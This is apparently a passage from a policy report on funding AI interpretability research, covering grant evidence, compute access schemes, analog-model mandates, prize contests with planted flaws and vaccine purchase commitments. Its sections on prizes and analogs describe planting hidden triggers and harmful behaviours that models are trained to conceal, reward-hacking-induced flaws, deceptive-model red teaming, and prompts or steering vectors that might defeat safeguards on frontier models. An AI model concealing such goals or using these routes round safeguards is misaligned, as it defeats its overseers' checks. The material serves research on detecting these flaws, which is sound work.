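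*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a comparison of two funders. A typical NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, chose people rather than projects. Its appointments usually lasted five years, the first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their appointments were funded for two more years.

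The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. It drew its comparison group from 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The institute's reviewers didn't produce a continuous score, so the study couldn't compare scientists just above and below a cutoff. Azoulay and colleagues instead gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees. In one version the weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated chance that someone with that record would be appointed. A prize winner with a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10% chance gets a weight of 1/9.

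Appointees published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This increase in failures makes the result more convincing, because failures should have become rarer if the institute had just picked rising stars.

Freedom is still only one possible cause. Appointees also had generous budgets, high status and contact with other leading scientists, and weighting can't adjust for promise that only the selection panel could see. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a scheme designed for a tiny elite would work at a larger scale.

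Howell's research on the US Air Force supports the same conclusion with a stronger design. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asked small firms for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force needed. According to the NBER summary, winning an open competition raised the chance that the military adopted the firm's technology, and increased venture capital and patenting. Winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on any of these. The open competitions attracted different firms, but they also had better results among firms that entered both kinds.

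A researcher whose 2024 grant specified work on sparse autoencoders would have had to finish it, or ask for permission to stop, even after Google DeepMind turned away from the method. A researcher with an open five-year award could have moved on at once. But it is difficult to choose who should get open awards. The Hughes institute could look for independent researchers who had made at least one important discovery, and young fields have few such people.

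The source of funding affects what happens to the results. Howell and her co-authors linked grant records at 22 universities to tax, patent and publication data, and found that researchers who lost federal funding published less but were twice as likely to be named on a patent. This was partly because private funders took over and kept more of the results for themselves. Frontier developers that pay for outside interpretability research would have the same incentive. Tax credits don't look like an easy substitute for grants. Credits for investors in young companies raised the number of such investments by about 18%, but apparently produced no new high-tech firms or jobs, partly because investors claimed them for deals they would have made anyway.

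### The price of changing subject

A government that wants more interpretability research quickly might try to attract scientists from other fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how much money this takes in medicine. The NIH sometimes sets aside funds for a topic it considers neglected and invites applications. Myers used text-similarity software to compare each invitation with each scientist's past papers, then looked at who applied. Across about 20 million pairs of scientists and invitations, a scientist applied to about one invitation in 1,800 on average.

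Similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimates that persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from past work takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early draft of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

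One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Three plausible next projects, each about one standard deviation from its neighbour, are a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. A move from speech recognition to interpretability might well be more than one standard deviation.

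Two things make the estimate less discouraging. Myers found that targeted invitations may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost. Machine learning researchers may also be cheaper to redirect than biomedical scientists, who are tied to their subjects partly by equipment, with single instruments often costing over $100,000. Machine learning researchers mostly use general-purpose chips, although their knowledge and interests will still make switching harder. A funder would probably get more for its money from doctoral students, who have no established subject to leave, and from people in neighbouring areas such as model evaluation.

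### Computing time without a model to study

Interpretability experiments differ a great deal in the computing they use and in how far they reach into the model.

| Experiment | Computing | What the researcher must have |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a prompt and compare the responses | Little | Ordinary access as a customer |
| Train a probe | Little | Activations |
| Steer a model | Little | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
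| Train a sparse autoencoder | Often large | Activations from a huge amount of text |
| Train a natural language autoencoder | Large | A copy of the model's weights to start from |
| Plant a flaw and look for it | Moderate to large | Weights, or a service for retraining the model |
| Trace a behaviour to its cause in training | Varies | Training data as well as the model |

Even large interpretability budgets can be modest by AI standards. The natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took 576 chip-hours. At the cloud price of about $12 per chip-hour used in *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), that would cost around $7,000. A real project would need many trial runs, and work on a frontier model would cost far more, but a university group could still pay for work on Gemma out of an ordinary grant.

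Outside researchers cannot run experiments that require a closed model's activations, however much money they have, because the model runs on its developer's computers. Customers send and receive text, while the activations stay inside the developer's system, and a compute grant does not change that. Researchers who try to get around this by probing a commercial product may also lose their accounts, a risk that a safe harbor could reduce.

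Lack of access changes which models researchers study. Bau and colleagues reported in March 2025 that interpretability research on reasoning models was concentrating on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model with public weights. OpenAI had earlier released reasoning models that Bau and colleagues thought were better, but outsiders couldn't examine their internals.

### Sending the experiment to the model

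The National Deep Inference Fabric is meant to let outside researchers work on a model without receiving a copy of it. Researchers submit a program that specifies which activations to record or change, and the fabric runs it on the same secure machines as the model and returns the results. The model's owner keeps the weights, monitors use of the system and limits how much researchers can download.

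A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. If downloads were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy it. But a researcher who wanted 8,000 activations for each of a billion tokens would need to download 16 terabytes, which would take more than four years. Any limit strict enough to protect the weights would also stop researchers from downloading the data for a sparse autoencoder. They would have to train it inside the fabric, which therefore needs spare chips next to the model, and their access would have to include time on those chips.

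The design answers the objection that openness means giving the model away, but it doesn't give developers a reason to take part. The fabric can provide access only to models whose owners agree or whose weights are already public, and Bau and colleagues want the government to make such access a national standard. They have an interest in that outcome, since Bau directs the fabric and another of the four, Tom McGrath, co-founded Goodfire. Developers might also worry that outsiders could learn from activations how to evade a model's safeguards, even without stealing its weights.

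### A national computing resource

The most detailed recent plan for public computing is section 423 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026. It would have the National Science Foundation set up a permanent National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) within a year of the law's passage. The NAIRR would offer computing time, data and places to test AI systems to researchers and students at American universities and nonprofits, to federal agencies, and to young companies with fewer than 500 employees.

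A "significant percentage" of each year's computing time would have to go to projects mainly about AI safety and security, or about other topics in the public interest. When demand exceeded supply, the operator would rank applications and consider these projects first. But the draft doesn't specify the percentage, and a project on crop disease could plausibly count as public-interest research. Section 423 doesn't mention interpretability, although the draft defines the term elsewhere and makes it one of the concerns of a new federal AI center.

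The NAIRR would also have to offer "structured access to artificial intelligence models" through a software interface. The wording allows either an interface like the fabric's, which would expose activations, or an ordinary commercial one, which would return only text. The provision could therefore be the most useful one for interpretability or make no difference to it. The section also doesn't oblige developers to supply models. Requiring the interface to support reading and changing activations, at least for open models, would partly resolve the ambiguity about access without naming any interpretability method.

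The other weakness is funding, since Section 423 sets no budget. It allows agencies to contribute funds or equipment, lets the operator charge fees above a free tier, and authorises the NAIRR to accept donations from private companies. The most likely donors of computing time are the cloud and AI companies whose models the researchers would want to examine. A donor could have influence without interfering in any project, because it could decide how much to give next year.

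Other funders mostly offer money, sometimes with computing time. The AI Quantified programme (AIQ) at DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds work on mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports the Alignment Project, makes its own grants for AI safety research and runs a competition. These programmes are young, so a study of their near misses would have few results. Their grantees still depend on open models unless a developer agrees to give them more access.

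### Should developers have to release a small copy?

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, propose a way to help researchers who lack access to closed models. Any company that released a frontier model would also release the weights of a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The company would give the analog a similar design, train it on the same data, and then train it further to imitate the large model, a process called *distillation*. It would publish the analog within one to three months, under a licence that let anyone study it. The scheme would be voluntary for a year and compulsory after that.

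This mandate covers the inputs to research, not its results. Nobody would have to use an immature method or reach a score that might be meaningless. If researchers stopped using sparse autoencoders, they could try other methods on the same analog. An official could easily check that the weights were public and of the right size, but checking that the company had used the same data would take an audit.

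The case depends on whether discoveries about a small model apply to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite two experiments, each of which used less than $80 of computing time. In one, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters and found a steering vector that disabled it. The trigger had also worked nearly every time in two larger models, but it worked less than 5% of the time after the researchers translated the vector for those models and applied it. In the other experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters had about the same effects on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as vectors made for that model.

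These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was eightfold, and an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model. The first experiment also used planted triggers, which are easier for tools to detect than accidental flaws. Translating a vector requires data from inside both models, so outsiders who discovered something on the analog would need the developer's help to find out whether it held for the frontier model. Narmeen Oozeer, one of the four people behind the proposal, also led the first experiment, so that experiment isn't independent support for it.

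Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only in frontier models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. In response, they propose continued testing and regular policy reviews. That is reasonable for a pilot, but less so for a legal duty that would begin a year later. If a large model had developed a hidden goal, a distilled copy might imitate its good behaviour without inheriting the goal, and researchers would then find nothing wrong with the copy.

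Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. This looks too low, because with the same data, computing cost is roughly proportional to a model's size. An analog with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters should therefore take about 0.5% to 5% of the computing, or $500,000 to $5 million for a $100 million training run. They acknowledge this relationship and reply that the analog can share data preparation and infrastructure with the main run. But nearly all of their estimate is chip time, which sharing wouldn't reduce. A frontier developer could afford the higher figure too, so cost isn't the best argument against the idea.

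Security is a better objection, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security check before release, allow up to three months' delay, cap the analog's abilities and have regulators issue guidance on filtering its outputs. But people who run a model on their own machines can remove the filter. A more serious problem is that the proposal assumes findings transfer from the small model to the large one. If a steering vector that makes the analog refuse dangerous requests also works on the frontier model, then a prompt that defeats the analog's safeguards may work there too. An analog that is more useful for research will therefore probably also be more useful to attackers, who could practise on it in private for as long as they liked.

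Developers would also object that an analog reveals trade secrets. Rivals could study its design, look for traces of its training data, or build a product on it. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that the wide range of permitted sizes hides how large the main model is, that companies need only describe their data in general terms, and that a small model is no substitute for a large one. They compare the duty to rules that make drug companies disclose enough for others to produce generics. But generics arrive after the patent has expired, while an analog would appear within three months. Developers would also be asked for training scripts or equivalent documentation, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect methods.

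Those who argue that openness does little commercial harm cite Meta's Llama models, which more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies have used and which, they say, cost Meta no measurable revenue. These studies show that researchers will use open weights when they have them. But Llama is much weaker evidence about how openness would affect a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose main product is access to a closed model.

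A cautious version would put the analog inside something like the National Deep Inference Fabric, where approved researchers could examine it without downloading it. That would make it harder for attackers to practise on it in secret and for rivals to copy it. But fewer people could take part, and somebody would have to decide whom to approve. The developer could also test a sample of the researchers' findings on the full model and report how many held up. After a year or two, a government would know whether small copies were informative enough to justify a mandate.

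### Finding out what a compute grant does

The studies by Howell, Azoulay and Myers all measure the effects of money, so they cannot show the effects of granting computing time. The main evidence for compute grants in interpretability is researchers' accounts of what they lack. Those accounts are believable, but they are limited evidence because most researchers in any field would accept more equipment.

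The NAIRR could close this gap fairly cheaply. The House draft already calls for ranked applications, yearly performance reviews and periodic independent assessments. If the operator also kept rejected applicants' scores and followed their later work, economists could compare projects on either side of the funding cutoff, as Howell did. The draft doesn't require the operator to keep these records, which would be hard to reconstruct later.

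A better study would separate computing time from access. Among applications too close to rank, the operator could draw lots for extra computing time, access to a closed model's activations, both or neither. A panel that didn't know who had received what would then judge whether each project had produced a method that worked on hidden flaws it hadn't seen. Suppose the success rates were 10% with neither, 12% with computing time alone, 20% with access alone and 40% with both. Then

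value of computing time without access = 12 − 10 = 2 percentage points

value of computing time with access = 40 − 20 = 20 percentage points

A funder that saw only the first figure would conclude that compute grants have little effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the second, the study would need about 80 projects in each of the two groups with access, or about 320 in total if all four groups were the same size. The field is so small that the operator would have to pool several years of applications or include short student projects. The study would also need at least one frontier developer to open a model to people chosen at random.

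## Contest experiments: what prizes get from researchers

Prizes rarely allow a comparison as useful as the one between grant applicants just above and just below the funding line, because most sponsors hold one contest and pay one winner. Economists have found a few exceptions, in which a sponsor repeated its contests for decades or varied the rules between similar groups.

### A century of farm machinery

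From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England ran annual competitions for ploughs, steam engines, harvesters and other machines. It usually announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched a hundred years of these records, covering 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, to British patents.

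For each type of machinery, they compared years when the society offered more prizes with years when it offered fewer. This comparison could be misleading if the society offered prizes where inventors were already busy. But between 1856 and 1872 it rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed cycle set in 1855, so the timing of a prize in those years had little to do with what inventors were working on.

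| Change in the prizes offered | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much cash | +7% | Less than +1% |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% |

Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals were more effective than money. The average cash prize was only about a third of the price of a winning machine, so inventors probably entered for the publicity and the society's approval, which helped them sell their machines.

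The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Over the whole century, the prizes had no detectable effect on patents. The society announced only 16 gold medals, often alongside cash, and some estimated effects shrink or become uncertain when the calculation accounts for both. Doubling the cash and adding a medal are also changes of different sizes, so their effects are hard to compare directly. Inventors may have delayed patents until their type of machine was eligible for a prize, although they showed no sign of switching between types to follow the prizes.

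Prizes had less encouraging results at a rival society, the Royal Society of Arts, which at first refused to reward patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand of its prizes and finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize. An interpretability contest that made entrants give up all commercial rights might similarly attract only methods that nobody expected to sell.

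The agricultural society's medals were valuable because farmers trusted its trials. After 1847 it kept the public out of the trials until the judges had finished, partly to prevent cheating. In 1877 it offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, tested the entries in a field, and decided none deserved it. An improved machine won the following year. A sponsor that can't tell whether an entry works has no good reason to withhold a prize, so its medal is worth little.

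### How many rivals, and how many prizes

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, competing in virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Some people signed up but didn't appear, so groups of different sizes worked on the same problem. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one room working on one problem.

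Boudreau and colleagues found that each extra rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, or 1.6%, presumably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. But a sponsor mostly cares about the best entry, and more entrants make it more likely that somebody finds an unusually good approach. The effect on the best score depended on the problem. Each extra rival lowered it by 5.5 points when a problem drew on a single area of knowledge, such as geometry, but raised it by about 2.2 points when the problem combined several areas and the right approach was less obvious. Going from 15 rivals to 20 would therefore lower the best score by 27 points on the first kind of problem and raise it by 11 on the second, where the average winning score was 314.

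Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of innovation policy, lists a related study of 755 contests with randomly assigned competitors. Most of the 2,775 contestants also did worse when they faced more rivals.

Interpretability resembles the less certain kind of problem, which favours letting many teams enter. But almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 people, and effort over two years may not follow the same pattern as effort over 75 minutes. Many entrants would also now give much of the work to AI agents. A crowded field wouldn't discourage the agents, but it might discourage the people paying for them.

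Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) tested how to divide prize money in a randomised experiment, reported in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*. They ran a weekend contest in Mexico with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific, giving entrants 54 hours to design software that would help small clinics share expensive medical equipment. After registration closed, the organisers randomly assigned 66 entrants, some of them teams, to compete for a single prize of $15,000, and another 66 to compete for ten prizes, from $6,000 down to $600, with the same total. The judges didn't know which entries came from which group.

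About a third of each group submitted something, whether they were offered one prize or ten, so the riskier single prize didn't deter people, even though most entrants said they would have preferred ten. Judges ranked the single-prize entries almost 25% higher for novelty. Overall quality was about 15% higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With only about 40 submissions, the experiment could have missed important effects, and novelty was one of five qualities the judges scored. Novelty is also an uncertain sign of progress in interpretability, because a new kind of explanation can still be false.

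Sponsors must also decide whether entrants can see one another's work. *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2013) tested how openness affects later innovation, using a two-week contest on a computational biology problem from Harvard Medical School. The 733 participants worked in matched groups under different rules. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, some could copy any submission as soon as it arrived, some saw nothing until the end, and some could look only in the second week. Sharing steered people towards improving known solutions, but they tried fewer approaches. Innovation Growth Lab therefore suggests that when no workable solution exists yet, sponsors should keep entries private until the contest ends. Most of interpretability's harder problems still lack a workable solution.

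### What the target rewards

None of these studies tests what happens when the sponsor chooses the wrong target. Three well-known contests show how much depends on that choice.

In 2004 the military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best one got a little over seven miles, so DARPA kept the money and doubled the prize. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. Judges could see whether a vehicle had reached the finish, which it couldn't do by only appearing to drive well. But the course had no ordinary traffic or pedestrians, and teams received the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start. Finishing it didn't show that a vehicle could drive among other cars, so DARPA had to hold a different contest in 2007 to test that.

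Netflix's target was easier to measure but further from what the company needed. In 2006 it offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. It measured error as

error = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Netflix's software scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the prize, so a winner had to reach about 0.857. Boudreau and colleagues count 5,169 individuals and teams who submitted entries. The winners reached 0.8567 in 2009 by combining a very large number of models. Netflix had already adopted two methods from an earlier interim winner, but it never used the full winning entry. Its engineers later explained that the extra accuracy didn't justify the work of installing it, and that the business had meanwhile moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, where other information mattered more than star ratings.

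An interpretability sponsor should copy one feature of the Netflix contest. Netflix reported progress using one set of hidden ratings and awarded the prize using another, and entrants couldn't tell which ratings belonged to which set. Tuning software to the public scoreboard would therefore gain a team nothing in the final judging.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which finished in August 2025, is the closest precedent for an interpretability contest because it used planted flaws. Teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4 million.

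Those 18 discoveries are the best argument for a contest built on planted flaws, since they show that skill at finding such flaws can carry over to real ones. But real flaws are easier to verify in software than in AI models. An entrant can prove that a software flaw exists by supplying an input that crashes the program, and the judges can confirm it without having known about the flaw beforehand. Someone who claims to have found an unplanted hidden goal in a language model usually has no comparable proof.

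### Prizes aimed at interpretability

Martian, the AI company whose researchers proposed the release of small analog models, is offering $1 million for interpretability work, mainly on models that write computer code. It wants progress on four problems: explanations often fail outside the examples that produced them, engineers seldom find them useful, they cover only fragments of a model, and the methods require too much labour or computing for the largest models. Martian chose code partly because researchers can run a program and check whether it works, which gives them an objective result to compare an explanation with.

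Martian says it will award the prize money according to how much progress each paper could make on the four problems, rather than for reaching a set target. The judges therefore have to predict a paper's influence, much as a grant committee does. This lets them reward theoretical work, which would earn nothing in a contest decided by scores. But they could also reward a persuasive explanation that is wrong, which is the risk in the earlier example of a sham method.

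Martian partly guards against this by asking for tests with known answers, such as tests on models implanted with secret knowledge, and for comparisons with simple alternatives like a probe or a reworded prompt. It also asks for checks that repairing one behaviour doesn't damage others. A good set of tests may be the prize's most valuable result, because every later contest will need one.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic funder, relies on secrecy instead. Its competition sets "red teams" against "blue teams", who try to detect when a language model's reasoning or statements are deceptive. The programme supports researchers at universities and nonprofits, and covers models that knowingly give harmful advice or defer too much to users. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*, the blinded design will force blue teams to reveal deceptive behaviour they didn't know about in advance.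 Blinding stops a team from choosing the example on which its tool looks best, but the team can still learn what red teams tend to do, especially if the same people set the problems every year.

The largest proposal is in the U.S. House of Representatives draft bill that would also create the NAIRR. Section 422 would require the White House science office to set up a programme of prize competitions within a year of the law's passage. The draft lists 14 subjects the programme may cover, including "explainability and mechanistic interpretability", but doesn't require a contest on any particular subject or set prize sums. For each contest, the office would have to publish a well-defined problem, the award, the measures of success and the procedure for checking entries.

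The publication rule would force officials to decide what counts as success before offering money. But a contest to find hidden flaws in test models fails if the organisers publish the flaws, so they could satisfy the rule by publishing the scoring method and keeping the models secret.

The draft would also end the programme five years after enactment, leaving about four years for contests if the office takes the full year to start. That may be enough time to make a known technique cheaper, but it is short for a field whose researchers still disagree about its basic concepts.

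Congress's auditors would have to study whether the prizes produced anything that wouldn't have existed otherwise, and whether grants or contracts would have done as well. The draft doesn't specify how. One way would be to rotate the prizes among subjects, as the agricultural society did. If officials fixed the order in advance or drew lots for it, economists could compare subjects whose turn had come with those still waiting. Four years would allow only a short rotation, but the comparison would still be more informative than a list of winners.

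### A sample contest with hidden flaws

Suppose a government measurement agency offers $3 million for a method that finds hidden flaws in language models. The contest uses an open model of about 27 billion parameters, which a university group can afford to study. The agency gives shortlisted teams free computing time so they don't have to risk their own money, and it awards nothing if no entry reaches a minimum score.

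Eight independent teams plant the flaws, and none of them may enter the contest. Each team chooses harmful behaviours and teaches them to models in several ways, for example through invented documents or sample conversations, then trains the models not to disclose them. In some cases the team instead rewards the model using a scoring system with a deliberate mistake, lets it learn whatever the mistake encourages, and then runs tests to find out what it learned. A flaw produced this way is closer to one that arises by accident.

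For every flawed model, the team makes a sound one, using the same training methods to teach something harmless, such as mentioning lighthouses often. Without these decoys, a program could score well just by detecting retraining.

Four of the teams supply 100 practice models with the answers, and the other four supply nothing in advance. Entrants then submit a working program, which the agency runs on 200 new models, 100 from each group of teams. Half of these models are flawed, but entrants don't know the proportion. The program can read and change activations and has a fixed amount of computing time for each model, but it has no access to the training data.

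For each model, the program either reports no flaw or describes one. To check a description, the agency gives it to a separate AI system and asks that system to predict how the model will respond to new prompts. The description counts as correct if it makes the predictions much more accurate and describes the planted behaviour. This avoids asking judges whether an explanation sounds convincing. The agency also runs an ordinary AI investigator that can only converse with the models. An entry has to beat this investigator to win, because otherwise the contest would pay for looking inside a model when a conversation would have worked as well.

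False alarms need a price. TopCoder offers a model for this in the final minutes of its contests, when programmers can try to break one another's code. A successful challenge earns 50 points and a failed one costs 25, so if p is the chance of being right, a challenge is worthwhile when

50p − 25(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/3

A penalty of 50 would raise the threshold to one half. The choice of penalty can decide who wins. Suppose one program reports flaws in 20 models and is right about 18, while another reports flaws in 80 and is right about 35.

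| Penalty for a wrong report | Cautious program | Eager program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 points | 1,750 points |
| 25 | 850 points | 625 points |
| 50 | 800 points | −500 points |

The agency should also publish each program's detection and false-alarm rates, because flaws may be far less common in practice than in the contest. Suppose a program detects 60% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half the models are flawed, 86% of those it flags will be flawed, but if only one model in 20 is flawed, that share falls to 24%.

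Only the 100 models from the four teams that supplied no practice models count towards the prize. This rule is meant to catch programs that have learned the planters' habits. The agency also scores the other 100 models for comparison.

| Flaws found | Practice teams' new models | Unfamiliar teams' models |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 30 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Program B | 38 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Program A's small drop could easily be chance. Program B is mostly tuned to how four teams plant flaws, and it would have won if the agency had tested only on those teams' models. The teams may still share habits, since they read the same papers, so the agency should recruit them from different countries and backgrounds and replace them for each contest. It should also give entrants feedback rarely and only on models that don't count towards the prize, as Netflix did with its ratings.

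Entries would stay private until the contest ends. The winner would then have to publish the method but could keep the right to sell it. A single large prize should encourage bolder attempts. The agency could also give a public certificate to every program that passes the minimum score. Certificates would cost little and might matter as much to a small company as the medals did to plough makers.

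A separate award could go to anyone who finds a fault in the original model that the organizers did not plant. The entrant would have to name the cause, propose a prompt change that removes the fault, and correctly predict what happens in new examples. For a language model, this is about the closest equivalent to a program crash that judges can verify. Current interpretability tools have mostly failed to help with such faults, so the award might go unclaimed for some time.

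### What the contest would leave unsolved

The planters can hide only flaws they can think of. If a future model develops a kind of goal that no researcher has imagined, a program's record against the eight teams would be of little use in predicting whether the program could find that goal. The contest would also use a model much smaller than the ones that worry governments most, and a program that works on the small model might fail on the larger ones.

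No score on planted flaws could show that a model has no hidden goals. Officials would be tempted to read scores that way, so the agency should forbid winners from advertising them as proof of safety.

A contest like this would exclude some research. A mathematician trying to define what makes an explanation correct would have no method to run on 200 models, and a successful definition might improve every later entry without winning anything. Such work needs grants, or a prize judged on papers, like Martian's.

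Even a winning program may never be used. The contest pays for a demonstration and gives nobody a reason to turn it into a product. The program might need an hour of computing for every page of text, or work on only one model's design, and a developer could decide, as Netflix did, that the improvement isn't worth the engineering.

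## Programme outcomes: promises to buy a product that does not yet exist

An advance market commitment (AMC), unlike a prize, pays only when someone buys the finished product, so the supplier has a reason to make it usable. The best-studied AMC subsidised a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia. The AMC helped get the vaccine to many more children in poorer countries, but there is little sign that it sped up research.

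### The parts of the promise

A company that develops a vaccine for poor countries faces a *hold-up problem*. Once it has paid for the research and built the factory, the aid agencies that buy vaccines can push the price down to little more than the cost of making another dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or never start. An advance market commitment (AMC) fixes the terms of purchase before the company invests.

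Gavi, an international alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, sets out the terms for the pneumococcal vaccine in *How it works*. A *target product profile* described the minimum features of an acceptable vaccine, including the strains it had to cover, and an independent committee decided whether each product met it. Suppliers promised to provide a share of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received the same share of a $1.5 billion fund, paid as an extra $3.50 on their early doses.

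A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, would get a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. At a subsidy of $3.50 a dose, this would cover about 107 million of the 500 million doses the company would deliver over ten years. It would receive $7 for each subsidised dose and at most $3.50 for each of the rest. The lower price, known as the *tail price*, was meant to keep the vaccine affordable for countries after the subsidy ran out.

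Linking the money to a promised quantity was an important improvement on the original design, which paid a subsidy on each dose until the fund was empty. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, show why that design gives a supplier little reason to build a larger factory. The fund would cover about 429 million doses at $3.50 each. A sole supplier making 30 million doses a year would collect all of it in about 14 years, and one making 60 million would collect it in about seven. The larger factory would earn the supplier the same subsidy sooner, but this is no advantage if the unspent fund earns interest for the supplier.

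Countries also paid a small part of the price, about $0.20 a dose. Kremer and colleagues call such a copayment a "kill switch", because a product that meets the specification still earns nothing if no country wants it.

### What $1.5 billion bought

Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged the money for pneumococcal vaccines in 2007, when pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. The programme started in 2009. Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* lists the agreements with GSK and Pfizer up to 2019. The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020.

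| Year signed | Supplier | Doses promised per year | Share of the fund | Initial tail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $225 million each | $3.50 |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $135 million each | $3.50 |
| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million | $3.40 |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million | $3.40 |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
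| 2020 | Serum Institute | 10 million (implied by its share) | $75 million | About $2 |

Purchases rose from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019. By then, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine. The share of children in Gavi-supported countries who received the full course rose from 1% in 2010 to 48% in 2018.

*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. It attributes the shortages to early forecasts that were too low, since the companies built only enough capacity to meet their agreements. Evaluators later told Gavi, however, that its forecasts had been structurally optimistic, which made manufacturers less confident. Both criticisms may be right about different years.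 They show how hard it is to promise a quantity in advance, even when demographers can count the people who will use the vaccine.

While there were only two suppliers, the price fell slowly, reaching $2.90 by 2019. The Serum Institute's vaccine now costs as little as $1.55, according to *Historic Milestone*, a July 2026 statement by Secure PCV Collaborators, a group that campaigns for wider use of the vaccine. The share of the world's infants receiving the full course reached 71% in 2025. India, which had introduced the vaccine in only five states in 2017, now covers 97% of its children.

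### Research or factories?

The AMC's first stated aim was to speed up the development of suitable vaccines. But a pneumococcal vaccine for rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and two that met the AMC's specification were already in advanced development when the donors chose the disease. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, completed in 2015, concluded that the programme had very little influence on research. The final evaluation for Gavi also found no evidence that the programme sped up work on new vaccines in development.

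The evaluators do credit the AMC with a smaller innovation. Suppliers developed multi-dose vials, which cut the cost per dose and made supply easier to expand. The Serum Institute's vaccine is the new product that the AMC most plausibly encouraged, because part of the fund was still available when it arrived. But the vaccine took a decade and also had substantial push funding, so nobody can tell how much the promised purchases contributed.

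The evidence on supply is better. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, compare the pneumococcal vaccine, which had an AMC, with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without one. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received it if its coverage had grown as slowly as that of the rotavirus vaccine.

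But rotavirus is only one comparison, and the two vaccines differed in more than their funding. Pneumococcus kills more children, and the evaluators thought demand for its vaccine might have been high even without the AMC. The three economists also helped design the programme. They acknowledge that there is no valid counterfactual, but argue that the vaccine saved lives so cheaply that even a small chance of speeding it up justified the AMC.

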